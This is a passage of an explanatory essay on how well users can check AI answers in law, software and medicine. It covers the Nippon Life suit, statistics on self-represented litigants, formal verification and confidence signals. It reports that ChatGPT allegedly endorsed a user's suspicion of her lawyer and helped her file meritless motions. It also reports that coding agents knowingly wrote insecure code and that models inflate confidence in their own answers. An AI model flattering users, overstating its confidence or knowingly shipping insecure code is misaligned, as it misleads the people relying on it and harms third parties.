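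Developers can prevent much of the first kind of mistake without relying on users. For example, Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several popular assistants search its database of real cases. If tools like this explain the fall in Charlotin's numbers, the count of fake cases is a poor guide to whether the public can rely on legal answers, because the harder errors may remain.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

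One lawsuit is mainly about advice that a citation lookup could not have checked. In March 2026, the Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois over what ChatGPT allegedly told Graciela Dela Torre. Nearly all the details come from Nippon, and no court has yet decided whether its account of the conversations is true.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) summarizes the allegations. Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim in January 2024. When she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it, he told her the release she had signed ruled this out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer was "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

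The court denied that motion on February 13, 2025, according to the National Law Review. She had filed a second lawsuit the day before. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, she filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena in the original case with ChatGPT's help. Kalish puts the total for both lawsuits at more than 60 filings. Nippon says the filings included an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of its lawyers.

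Dela Torre could have looked up the invented citation, but that would not have told her whether she could reopen the case, which depended on the release and the terms on which the court had closed the case. She had already used the most reliable check available to a layperson by asking someone qualified, her lawyer, and the court's ruling later showed that the lawyer was right. If Nippon's account is accurate, she then used the chatbot to check the lawyer's answer and believed the chatbot instead.

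Her suspicion was not absurd, since lawyers do sometimes mislead clients. But ChatGPT had only her letters and a leading question to go on. A second lawyer would have been a better but more expensive check. Without the full conversation, we cannot know whether ChatGPT also told her to consult one.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Nippon also wants a permanent ban on ChatGPT giving individuals legal advice, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. That ban would go further than the strict version of the rule, because it would apparently make no exception for individuals who can check the advice.

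In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also said that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", and that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone break an agreement. These two claims can both be true, since a book of legal forms can help people write court papers without intending anything, though Kalish thinks they conflict. Nippon's stronger reply is that a tool's maker is responsible for it, and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's.

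The case was still pending when Kalish wrote in October 2026. Nippon relies on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish notes that Nippon did not use a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which seems to fit better. OpenAI could therefore win because Nippon chose the wrong law, and that ruling would give other courts little guidance on legal advice given by chatbots.

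### People who have nobody else to ask

A developer that applied the strict version of the rule to law would give lawyers an assistant and refuse laypeople. The most serious objection to the rule is that this would take help away from the people with the fewest alternatives. Many people both need a legal answer from an assistant and can't check it because they can't afford a lawyer.

Some people value AI's help with lawsuits. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a father named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and used AI with his son to write lawsuits in early 2025. He called it "a game changer" and has had some early success in court. He is also a software engineering manager at Google, so he is hardly typical of people who can't afford legal help.

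The rise in self-representation partly fits the objection. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compared the share of federal plaintiffs without lawyers in fiscal 2025 with the average for 2010 to 2022. The share rose most in lawsuits that involve a lot of drafting. In intellectual property and employment cases, where people can more easily get a lawyer, it rose by 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. In appeals over Social Security benefits, it fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. The law caps representatives' fees in those appeals, and representatives handle most of the claims. People seem to turn to chatbots less when they can get affordable human help.

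*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) offers some evidence against the simplest form of the objection. The increase in self-represented plaintiffs does not closely match the poorer groups that people usually mean when they discuss access to justice. Some of the new plaintiffs may be able to afford a lawyer but think their claim isn't worth the fee. Others may have been turned down by a lawyer, perhaps for good reason. A developer can't easily tell these people apart from someone facing eviction with no money.

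### How a chatbot compares with no help

The objection assumes that a chatbot is better than nothing. People without lawyers were already doing badly before chatbots existed. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, so even fairly unreliable help might be an improvement.

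So far, court records don't show one. Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases that ended within 180 days before and after ChatGPT's release. Judges dismissed about 60% of the earlier cases and 63% of the later ones. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. These figures cover everyone without a lawyer, including people who never used AI.

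Cohen-Sasson tried to separate the two groups by looking for signs of AI in the wording of complaints about civil rights and certain other federal laws. Complaints with strong signs of AI contained more citations, but judges dismissed 61.1% of these cases, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs were no more likely to win. The complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, which could easily have convinced the people filing them that they had a good case.

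This doesn't prove that AI made the complaints worse. People with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, and the complaints with signs of AI came more often from people with no earlier lawsuit in the sample. The method also misses people who used a chatbot for research and then wrote in their own words.

Both studies also leave out people who would never have sued without AI and so would have received nothing. Shah and Levy's counts suggest what such people might gain. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 in mid-2025, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. The records don't show whether a settlement was a fair payment or a few hundred dollars to get rid of a nuisance suit. Still, 500 more settlements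 a quarter is a real benefit if AI is the cause and even half of them were fair.

The settlements should be weighed against what the other plaintiffs lost. Starting a federal case costs $405, and a person can spend months on it. A dismissal can also prevent them from suing again with better advice. Chatbots presumably spare some people these losses by helping them see that they have no case before they file, but court records can't show how many.

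On this evidence, the access objection is a good enough reason to reject a blanket refusal, but it doesn't show that current assistants are good for their users. The losses probably differ by task. When a chatbot explains what a summons means or fills in a standard court form, a layperson can check its work against the court's own instructions. But if it tells someone to dismiss a lawyer and reopen a settled case, the flaws in that advice may not appear until a judge rules. Under a graduated version of the rule, the developer could keep the first kind of help open to everyone and have the assistant respond to requests for the second kind by naming the deadline, the main risk and a free legal clinic. This would not help everyone, since some people will have no clinic nearby.

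### Costs that fall on courts and opponents

Bad medical advice usually hurts the patient who follows it, but a bad lawsuit also costs the other side money. In *Crespo v. Tesla*, a self-represented man who had cited fake cases had to apologize to the opposing lawyers and pay $921 toward their fees. In *Muhammad v. Gap*, an Ohio judge worried that people would use AI to flood courts with papers that only look like legal argument, and that defendants would have to pay to read them. The court eventually declared that plaintiff a vexatious litigant and dismissed the case for good.

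Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite fake cases still win because they were right about the dispute itself (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Even then, the judge and the opposing side have to search for the fake cases.

Shah and Levy measured the wider burden by counting docket entries, which record every filing, order and scheduled event in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from a rise in the number of cases, but the average number of entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers are probably also using AI to write more.

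So far, self-represented cases have taken about as long to finish as before. But courts can't turn cases away when they are busy, and only Congress can add federal judges. If the trend continues, people with good claims, including poor people without lawyers, will wait longer. This weakens the access objection a little, because the people it is meant to protect also need courts to have time to read their filings.

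These burdens are a reason to count harm to others when deciding where to offer an assistant, but they don't all come from answers that users failed to check. A perfectly accurate chatbot would also lead to more lawsuits, some of which would deserve to succeed. A court could reduce the burden of invented citations by running every new filing through an automatic citation check and returning those that fail, so that filings would be checked even when litigants didn't think to do it themselves. Free Law Project already offers such a check to developers.

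### New York's proposal

New York legislators have considered *Senate Bill S7263A* (New York State Senate, 2025), which would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals". The bill also covers chatbots that don't claim to be lawyers or doctors. StateScoop reports that it would prohibit chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue if one did.

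Under the New York bill, a company could not escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine, according to Mondaq's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. This provision makes sense, because a general warning does little to help users find errors. But a company facing lawsuits of uncertain size would probably refuse many harmless questions too. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins. A tenant who asked how long she had to answer an eviction notice could be refused because the company's lawyers weren't sure which side of that line the answer fell on.

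The bill has not become law. A Senate committee approved it 6–0, and it reached the stage before a full Senate vote. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists its last action as a referral to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026. Unless both houses pass the bill by the end of 2026, when the legislative session ends, supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

Such a law would also do little for an opponent in Nippon's position, because the right to sue belongs to users. In a similar case in New York, the person who had relied on the chatbot could seek compensation if she showed that its advice had caused her loss, but the insurer would still have to answer her motions.

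## Software, where tests and proofs can do the checking

When a chatbot's answer is a computer program, machines can do much more of the checking than they can for a legal citation, where a lookup can confirm that the case exists but not that it supports the argument. A user can run the program, a test suite can try it on many inputs, and a computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof that the program behaves correctly on every input. Software is therefore where the rule of matching deployment to users' ability to check answers should be most likely to work.

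### What a run, a test and a proof each establish

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot for a small program that reports the week's highest temperature. The program starts with zero as the highest so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The gardener tries it on a week in June and gets 24 degrees, which is right. For a January week that never got above −2, it wrongly reports 0.

Running the program showed only that it worked for one week in June. Anyone who can recognize a correct result can do this kind of check.

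A test suite is a stored set of inputs with the results they should produce. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified but Vacuous* that passing one shows that no tested input triggered a bug, but not how the program handles other inputs. For example, ten tests based on summer weeks would all pass even if the program mishandled frost. Someone has to think of testing for frost, and an AI that overlooked it when writing the program may overlook it again when writing the tests.

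Programmers also use *fuzzing*, in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing would probably miss the gardener's bug, because the program reports 0 instead of crashing. It also covers only a tiny share of possible inputs. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 38 million years to try them all.

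A proof can cover every permitted input. The programmer first writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. The gardener's specification could require that the result is one of the week's temperatures and that no temperature that week is higher. The programmer then proves that the code meets the specification for all permitted inputs, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The faulty program can't be proved correct because it doesn't meet the specification.

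Until recently, few non-specialists could produce such proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). LLMs have made proofs much easier to produce, and their tendency to make things up does little damage here because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

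### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic reported on a project with Theorem, a formal verification startup. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs about 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). All the libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software.

The researchers started from the existing fuzz tests. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes its input to the library. A fuzzer usually runs the entry point on as many inputs as it can. Claude instead had to prove that the program would finish normally on *every* input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. Claude did this for 239 entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the Rocq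 proof checker confirmed the proofs.

The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of these, in the libexpat library, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Where Claude had to repair the code first, the proof covers the repaired version, so people running an older copy get no guarantee.

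The proofs also assume a simplified computer. The researchers modeled the Linux operating system and a RISC-V chip, a type few laptops use, with a fixed amount of memory. Each program did one thing at a time and loaded no outside code while running. The proofs therefore don't cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once, or when the hardware misbehaves. Claude could not prove the property for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those so others can try.

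The most important limit is the property itself, because a library or the gardener's program could satisfy it and still return a wrong answer without crashing.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

Someone who uses one of these libraries doesn't need to read 180 million lines of proof, but she does need to trust that the proof checker works, that the modeled computer matches the real one, and that "never crashes" is what she cares about. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verifying the compiled program, the instructions the chip runs, removes the need to trust the compiler. People still have to trust the models of the chip and of Linux, and both are large.

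A small omission in a specification can make a proof useless. Suppose the gardener's specification required only that no temperature in the week be higher than the result. The faulty program meets that requirement even in the frosty week, when it reports 0, because no temperature that week was higher than 0. A proof that the program meets the specification would be valid even though its answer is wrong.

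Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve a standard set of coding exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, which accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The researchers blame the use of acceptance as a measure of quality, since the method they were reproducing did not call for such statements. When they used a stricter method that required every program to refer to a specification, 11.5% of verified programs on one set of exercises and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

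AI can also write the specification, but less reliably than it writes code. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 581 programming problems in ordinary language and asked for exact specifications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and other leading models got 51.1% to 57.8%. Models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. An LLM asked to judge the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the researchers' tests had caught.

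A person therefore still has to decide whether the property is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, add in *The proof is in the spec* that someone must also confirm that the mathematical model matches the real code. In one case they describe, researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a widely used database, and got essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's own code.

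Reading the specifications is a much smaller job than reading the proofs. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of several security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip description. Hardly any of Signal's users could read those 26,000 lines, but a few experts could read them once on behalf of all users.

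### Apps built by people who cannot program

People who can't program now build apps by describing them to an AI and publishing the result without reading the code. Programmers sometimes do the same, and both groups call it *vibe coding*. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of non-developers, novices and professionals, found that non-developers more often let the AI write all the code.

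A piano teacher who builds a booking app this way can see whether parents can book a lesson and whether the reminders arrive. But she can't tell whether a stranger could download every child's name and address, because the app looks the same on her screen either way.

Automated tools can miss such a leak too. It is often a *logic bug*, meaning that the software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Nothing crashes when a stranger reads the list of children, so even a proof like the ones for the 123 libraries would not rule out the leak. Wayne's *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) points out that a property has to be specified before it can be verified, and the teacher probably never thought to ask that the list be kept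 private.

Code that people accept with little involvement seems to have more security flaws. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions with AI coding tools and used an automatic scanner to count the vulnerabilities each set of changes introduced.

| How the code was written | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| By a person alone | 0.12 |
| By a person and an AI together | 0.15 |
| Vibe coded | 0.47 |

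At these rates, 20,000 lines of vibe-coded software would contain about nine flaws, compared with two or three if a person had written it alone. The middle row suggests that AI assistance adds little risk if a person stays involved. But people may vibe code different kinds of projects from the ones they write carefully, and a scanner finds only the patterns it looks for. The study also compares ways of working, so it can't show how non-programmers compare with programmers.

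Users also can't count on getting secure code by luck or because a friend did. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) tested AI coding agents in eight configurations that varied the model, instructions and supporting software. None eliminated all the vulnerabilities the researchers looked for. They ran each test three times under the same conditions, and in 22% of cases the vulnerability appeared in some runs but not others. The agents often recognized a security risk and still wrote the insecure code.

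A 2025 incident shows how such flaws reach the public. Matt Palmer, who worked at the AI coding company Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps built with Lovable, a competing service that turns descriptions into working apps. In 170 of them, about one in ten, missing or faulty database rules let outsiders access data they should not have seen. The exposed data included names, email addresses and secret keys for other services. According to the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database, CVE-2025-48757, Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting their app's data.

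Many of those customers had chosen Lovable because they couldn't read or write code. They had presumably tried their apps and found that they worked. This is indirect evidence that non-programmers miss leaks, though some of the owners may have been programmers, and a scan of published apps leaves out anyone who had already fixed a leak. The survey doesn't settle the question, because respondents described their own practices and couldn't report flaws they had missed.

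*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that Lovable now offers a security scan that uses LLMs to find problems and can fix them automatically. The researchers ran a different scanner on seven early-stage vibe-coded products and found weaknesses in several. Non-programmers can run a scan like this, but a clean result covers only the problems the scan looks for.

### One app, several answers about checking

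The piano teacher can check some properties of her app well and others hardly at all.

| Property of the app | What she can try | How good a check it is |
|---|---|---|
| Parents can book a free lesson | Book one herself | Good |
| Monthly bills are correct | Work out a few by hand | Fairly good, but it may miss unusual months |
| Two parents can't book the same lesson at the same moment | Ask two friends to try it | Poor, because the failure depends on exact timing |
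| Strangers can't read families' details | Log out and try to open the pages | Poor, because an attacker can go straight to the database |

Whether users can check an answer depends on which property they are checking, so it makes little sense to label software as a domain users can check, or the teacher as a user who can't check it. Likewise, the bus driver can compare the ibuprofen dose with the leaflet in a minute, but he is unlikely to notice that the answer omits diuretics. When the easy properties turn out to be right, people may even become less careful about the rest, as the litigant might after finding that every case in a brief exists.

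A developer who applies the rule should ask which failures would do serious harm, and who or what would catch each one. If the user can't catch a failure, the developer can sometimes design the tool so that she doesn't have to. For example, an app builder could keep every new database private until its owner opens it, and refuse to publish an app whose customer list anyone can read. Neither measure requires the teacher to understand databases, and both let her keep using the tool. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, the most effective measures were instructions to write production-ready code and stronger safeguards in the software around the model, and a developer can build in both.

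### Why medicine and law are harder

A proof checker can examine the whole program, but a medical question often turns on details that only the patient knows, and people in the Oxford trial often left out symptoms they had been given in writing. A proof that a treatment suits the patient *as described* would be of little use if the description left out a diuretic the patient was taking.

The checker also needs an exact model of how the thing being checked behaves. Engineers can write one for a chip, because it is designed to respond the same way each time it gets the same instruction. Nobody has such a model of the human body, and a drug that helps one patient can fail in another with the same symptoms. Law is also hard to model exactly, even though legislatures write the rules down, because judges decide what a word like "reasonable" means in each case, and a later court may disagree.

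Even with perfect information, people may disagree about what a correct answer is. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can define what an engine must do, but there is no formula for a good seat, and correctness gets harder to define the closer a part is to the user. Keles writes only about software, but the point applies at least as well to a patient deciding on a risky operation or a plaintiff weighing a low settlement, because the right choice depends partly on what that person wants.

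Trying out an answer is also much easier in software. A programmer can run a program a million times on copies of the data and discard the results, whereas a wrong treatment may permanently harm a patient and a settled lawsuit may be impossible to reopen. Everyone who uses the same version of a library can rely on one proof about it, while each patient's combination of illnesses and medicines may need a fresh check.

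Machines can still check parts of these answers, such as whether a dose exceeds the maximum for someone's weight, whether two drugs have a known interaction, or when a filing deadline falls. A pharmacy's computer could catch the driver's ibuprofen problem if its records listed all his tablets. The user, or a professional who reviews the answer, still has to judge the rest.

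## Whether confidence signals show users which answers to doubt

The bus driver who asked about ibuprofen could not tell that the answer left out diuretics. But if the chatbot had marked it as doubtful, he could have phoned a pharmacy without knowing anything about kidneys. Reliable warnings would therefore weaken the case for withholding an assistant from people who can't check its answers. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of AI users considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, and 77% said the same of legal advice, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes.

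### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge a confidence signal by two properties. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so a well-calibrated assistant is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

In the invented example below, three assistants answer the same ten questions and state their confidence in each answer. All three get the same seven right and the same three wrong.

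| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in six of the right answers | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Confidence in the seventh right answer | 70% | 25% | 99% |
| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 70% | 25% | 95% |
| Calibration | Perfect | Perfect | Poor |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, because it always states 70% confidence and is right seven times out of ten. But because every answer has the same score, a user can't tell which three to doubt, so she has to check all ten or none. Assistant B is also perfectly calibrated. All six of its 100% answers are right, and so is one of its four 25% answers, so she can find every error by checking only those four. Assistant C is badly calibrated, because its 95% answers are all wrong. Someone who knew to distrust 95% could pick out every error,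 but most people would find that score reassuring.

Calibration error is usually measured by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging those gaps, weighted by group size. For Assistant C it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 95, or 29.2 percentage points. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assistant B's ten answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 18 pairs and ties in three, which gives 19.5 out of 21, or 0.93.

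Even a signal with fairly good discrimination produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant flags 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a discrimination of 0.75. If it is wrong 10% of the time, in 1,000 answers it flags 70 wrong ones and 180 right ones. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, it flags 14 wrong ones and 196 right ones. Users who check the flagged answers and find them right 14 times out of 15 will probably stop checking.

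### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence

An LLM calculates how probable each possible next word is, so researchers can often measure how much probability it gave to its chosen answer. Users don't normally see that number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information people get from the wording of an answer. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but its models are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

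The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. They recruited 301 US adults and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Participants then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

With the models' ordinary explanations, discrimination was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' own confidence but only about 0.59 or 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it was missing from the explanations people read. Participants' estimates were also much worse calibrated than the models' confidence. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were no better calibrated than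 those who didn't. With GPT-3.5, calibration error was about 29 points for both groups.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the answers. Each answer said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Both wording and length strongly affected how much people believed an answer. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text made answers more convincing without helping people judge them.

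Each question appeared with every wording, so "I am not sure" often accompanied an answer the model had rated as very probable. The researchers then simulated a more honest assistant by keeping only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. Calibration error fell substantially for all three models, although people's estimates generally remained worse calibrated than the models' confidence. The evidence that people also distinguished correct from incorrect answers better was very strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM 2. No participant used an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence, so people might respond differently once they got used to one.

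Matched wording did not help people answer more questions correctly. In the exam part of the study, participants also chose their own answers, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to find better ones. A warning is therefore most useful to someone who can ask another source.

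### Hedged wording and confidence labels

In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...", according to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The impersonal phrase "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can make people more accurate. If people did become more accurate in the experiment, they gained more by rejecting wrong answers than they lost by rejecting right ones. But the two phrases convey much the same information, so people must have been responding partly to tone.

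Later experiments have been less encouraging. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject right answers.

Warren and colleagues' own experiment, published in October 2026, tested several kinds of confidence indicator on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong. For example, the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence expressing high or low confidence alongside source icons. Another group saw only the icons.

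People rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people barely noticed the errors. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Marking an answer as low confidence therefore lowered its rating about as much as an error did, but even low-confidence answers scored well above the middle of the scale.

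The low-confidence indicators made people doubt right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment can't show how many answers they would have rejected. The results do suggest that readers take an indicator at face value and can't tell when it is misplaced, so low-confidence indicators are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Confidence indicators also seemed to have less effect on the medical question, even though medicine is where people say they want them most.

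Users may also misunderstand what confidence means. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

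### Uncertainty in whole answers, words and claims

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In May 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed signals work better. They gave 192 people in the US, who had degrees but didn't work in medicine, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions each, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the response or search the web before deciding.

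One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single score that the model had given its whole answer when asked. A third saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability. The fourth saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The table shows how often people rejected the model's answer, calculated from the published rates of agreement.

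| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 48.3% | 17.3% |
| One score for the whole answer | 44.9% | 23.4% |
| Shading on single words | 42.7% | 11.4% |
| Scores for claims and the relations between them | 48.1% | 18.0% |

None of the displays led people to reject more wrong answers. With one score for the whole answer, people rejected slightly fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though these differences could be due to chance. With shaded words, they rejected fewer answers of both kinds, and this was the only display that measurably changed how often people agreed with the model overall. The diagram hardly changed anything. Participants' accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the groups, with no measurable difference between them.

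The diagram changed how people checked. Those who saw it searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information, and opened fewer links. They searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong but only 16% of those it got right. In the group without uncertainty information, search rates did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers, as in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The diagram may therefore have helped people skip unnecessary checks, although it did not measurably save them time or make them more accurate.

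Searching the web didn't always help on questions this hard. One participant reported carefully checking answers online and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right, no better than random guessing.

The displays might have worked better with better uncertainty scores. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good scores because they wanted to reflect how current methods perform. Word shading can also mislead users, because a model may give a word a low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, and may give a wrong dose a very high probability. A user who sees no red on the dose could easily take that as confirmation that it is correct.

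### Why the signal itself may be poor

After training an LLM to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and hold conversations, which makes it more useful but can make its confidence scores less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points of error.

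They then gave each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They presented the same answer sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. On average, the models' confidence was 16, 18 or 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. All six models were open-weight, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

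Training on people's preferences may be partly responsible. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so a model trained on those preferences may learn to sound more convincing than it should. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research that found a similar bias in the automated graders used in training, which favored confident answers whether or not they were correct.

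Developers can reduce the model's overconfidence without retraining it by presenting its answer as if the user had written it and then asking for a confidence score. This improved calibration, but better calibration doesn't necessarily help users find errors. Lowering every score by 20 points would make an overconfident model better calibrated, but users still couldn't use the scores to tell wrong answers from right ones any better than before.

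The wording of ordinary answers is often a particularly weak signal. Tao and colleagues tested how well hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" separated models' right answers from wrong ones, counting a refusal as zero confidence. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions.

| How GPT-5 mini expressed confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
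| Its ordinary wording | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Wording after an instruction to hedge when uncertain | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| A numerical score on request | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On two of the three sets, a user who judged GPT-5 mini's answers by its ordinary wording would have done little better than chance. The numerical scores were much more useful, so the model could produce a better signal than users normally see. Developers have replaced many of the models tested in this 2025 study, but the study shows that a plain instruction can make wording more informative.

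A developer could also rewrite answers to match a corrected confidence score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate using questions with known answers, and looks up hedging phrases of the right strength. Another LLM rewrites the answer with those phrases. This improved calibration by up to 58%, but LLMs rather than people judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The adjustment also moves all the scores along a single curve, so an answer that sounded more confident than another should still do so afterwards, even if it is wrong.

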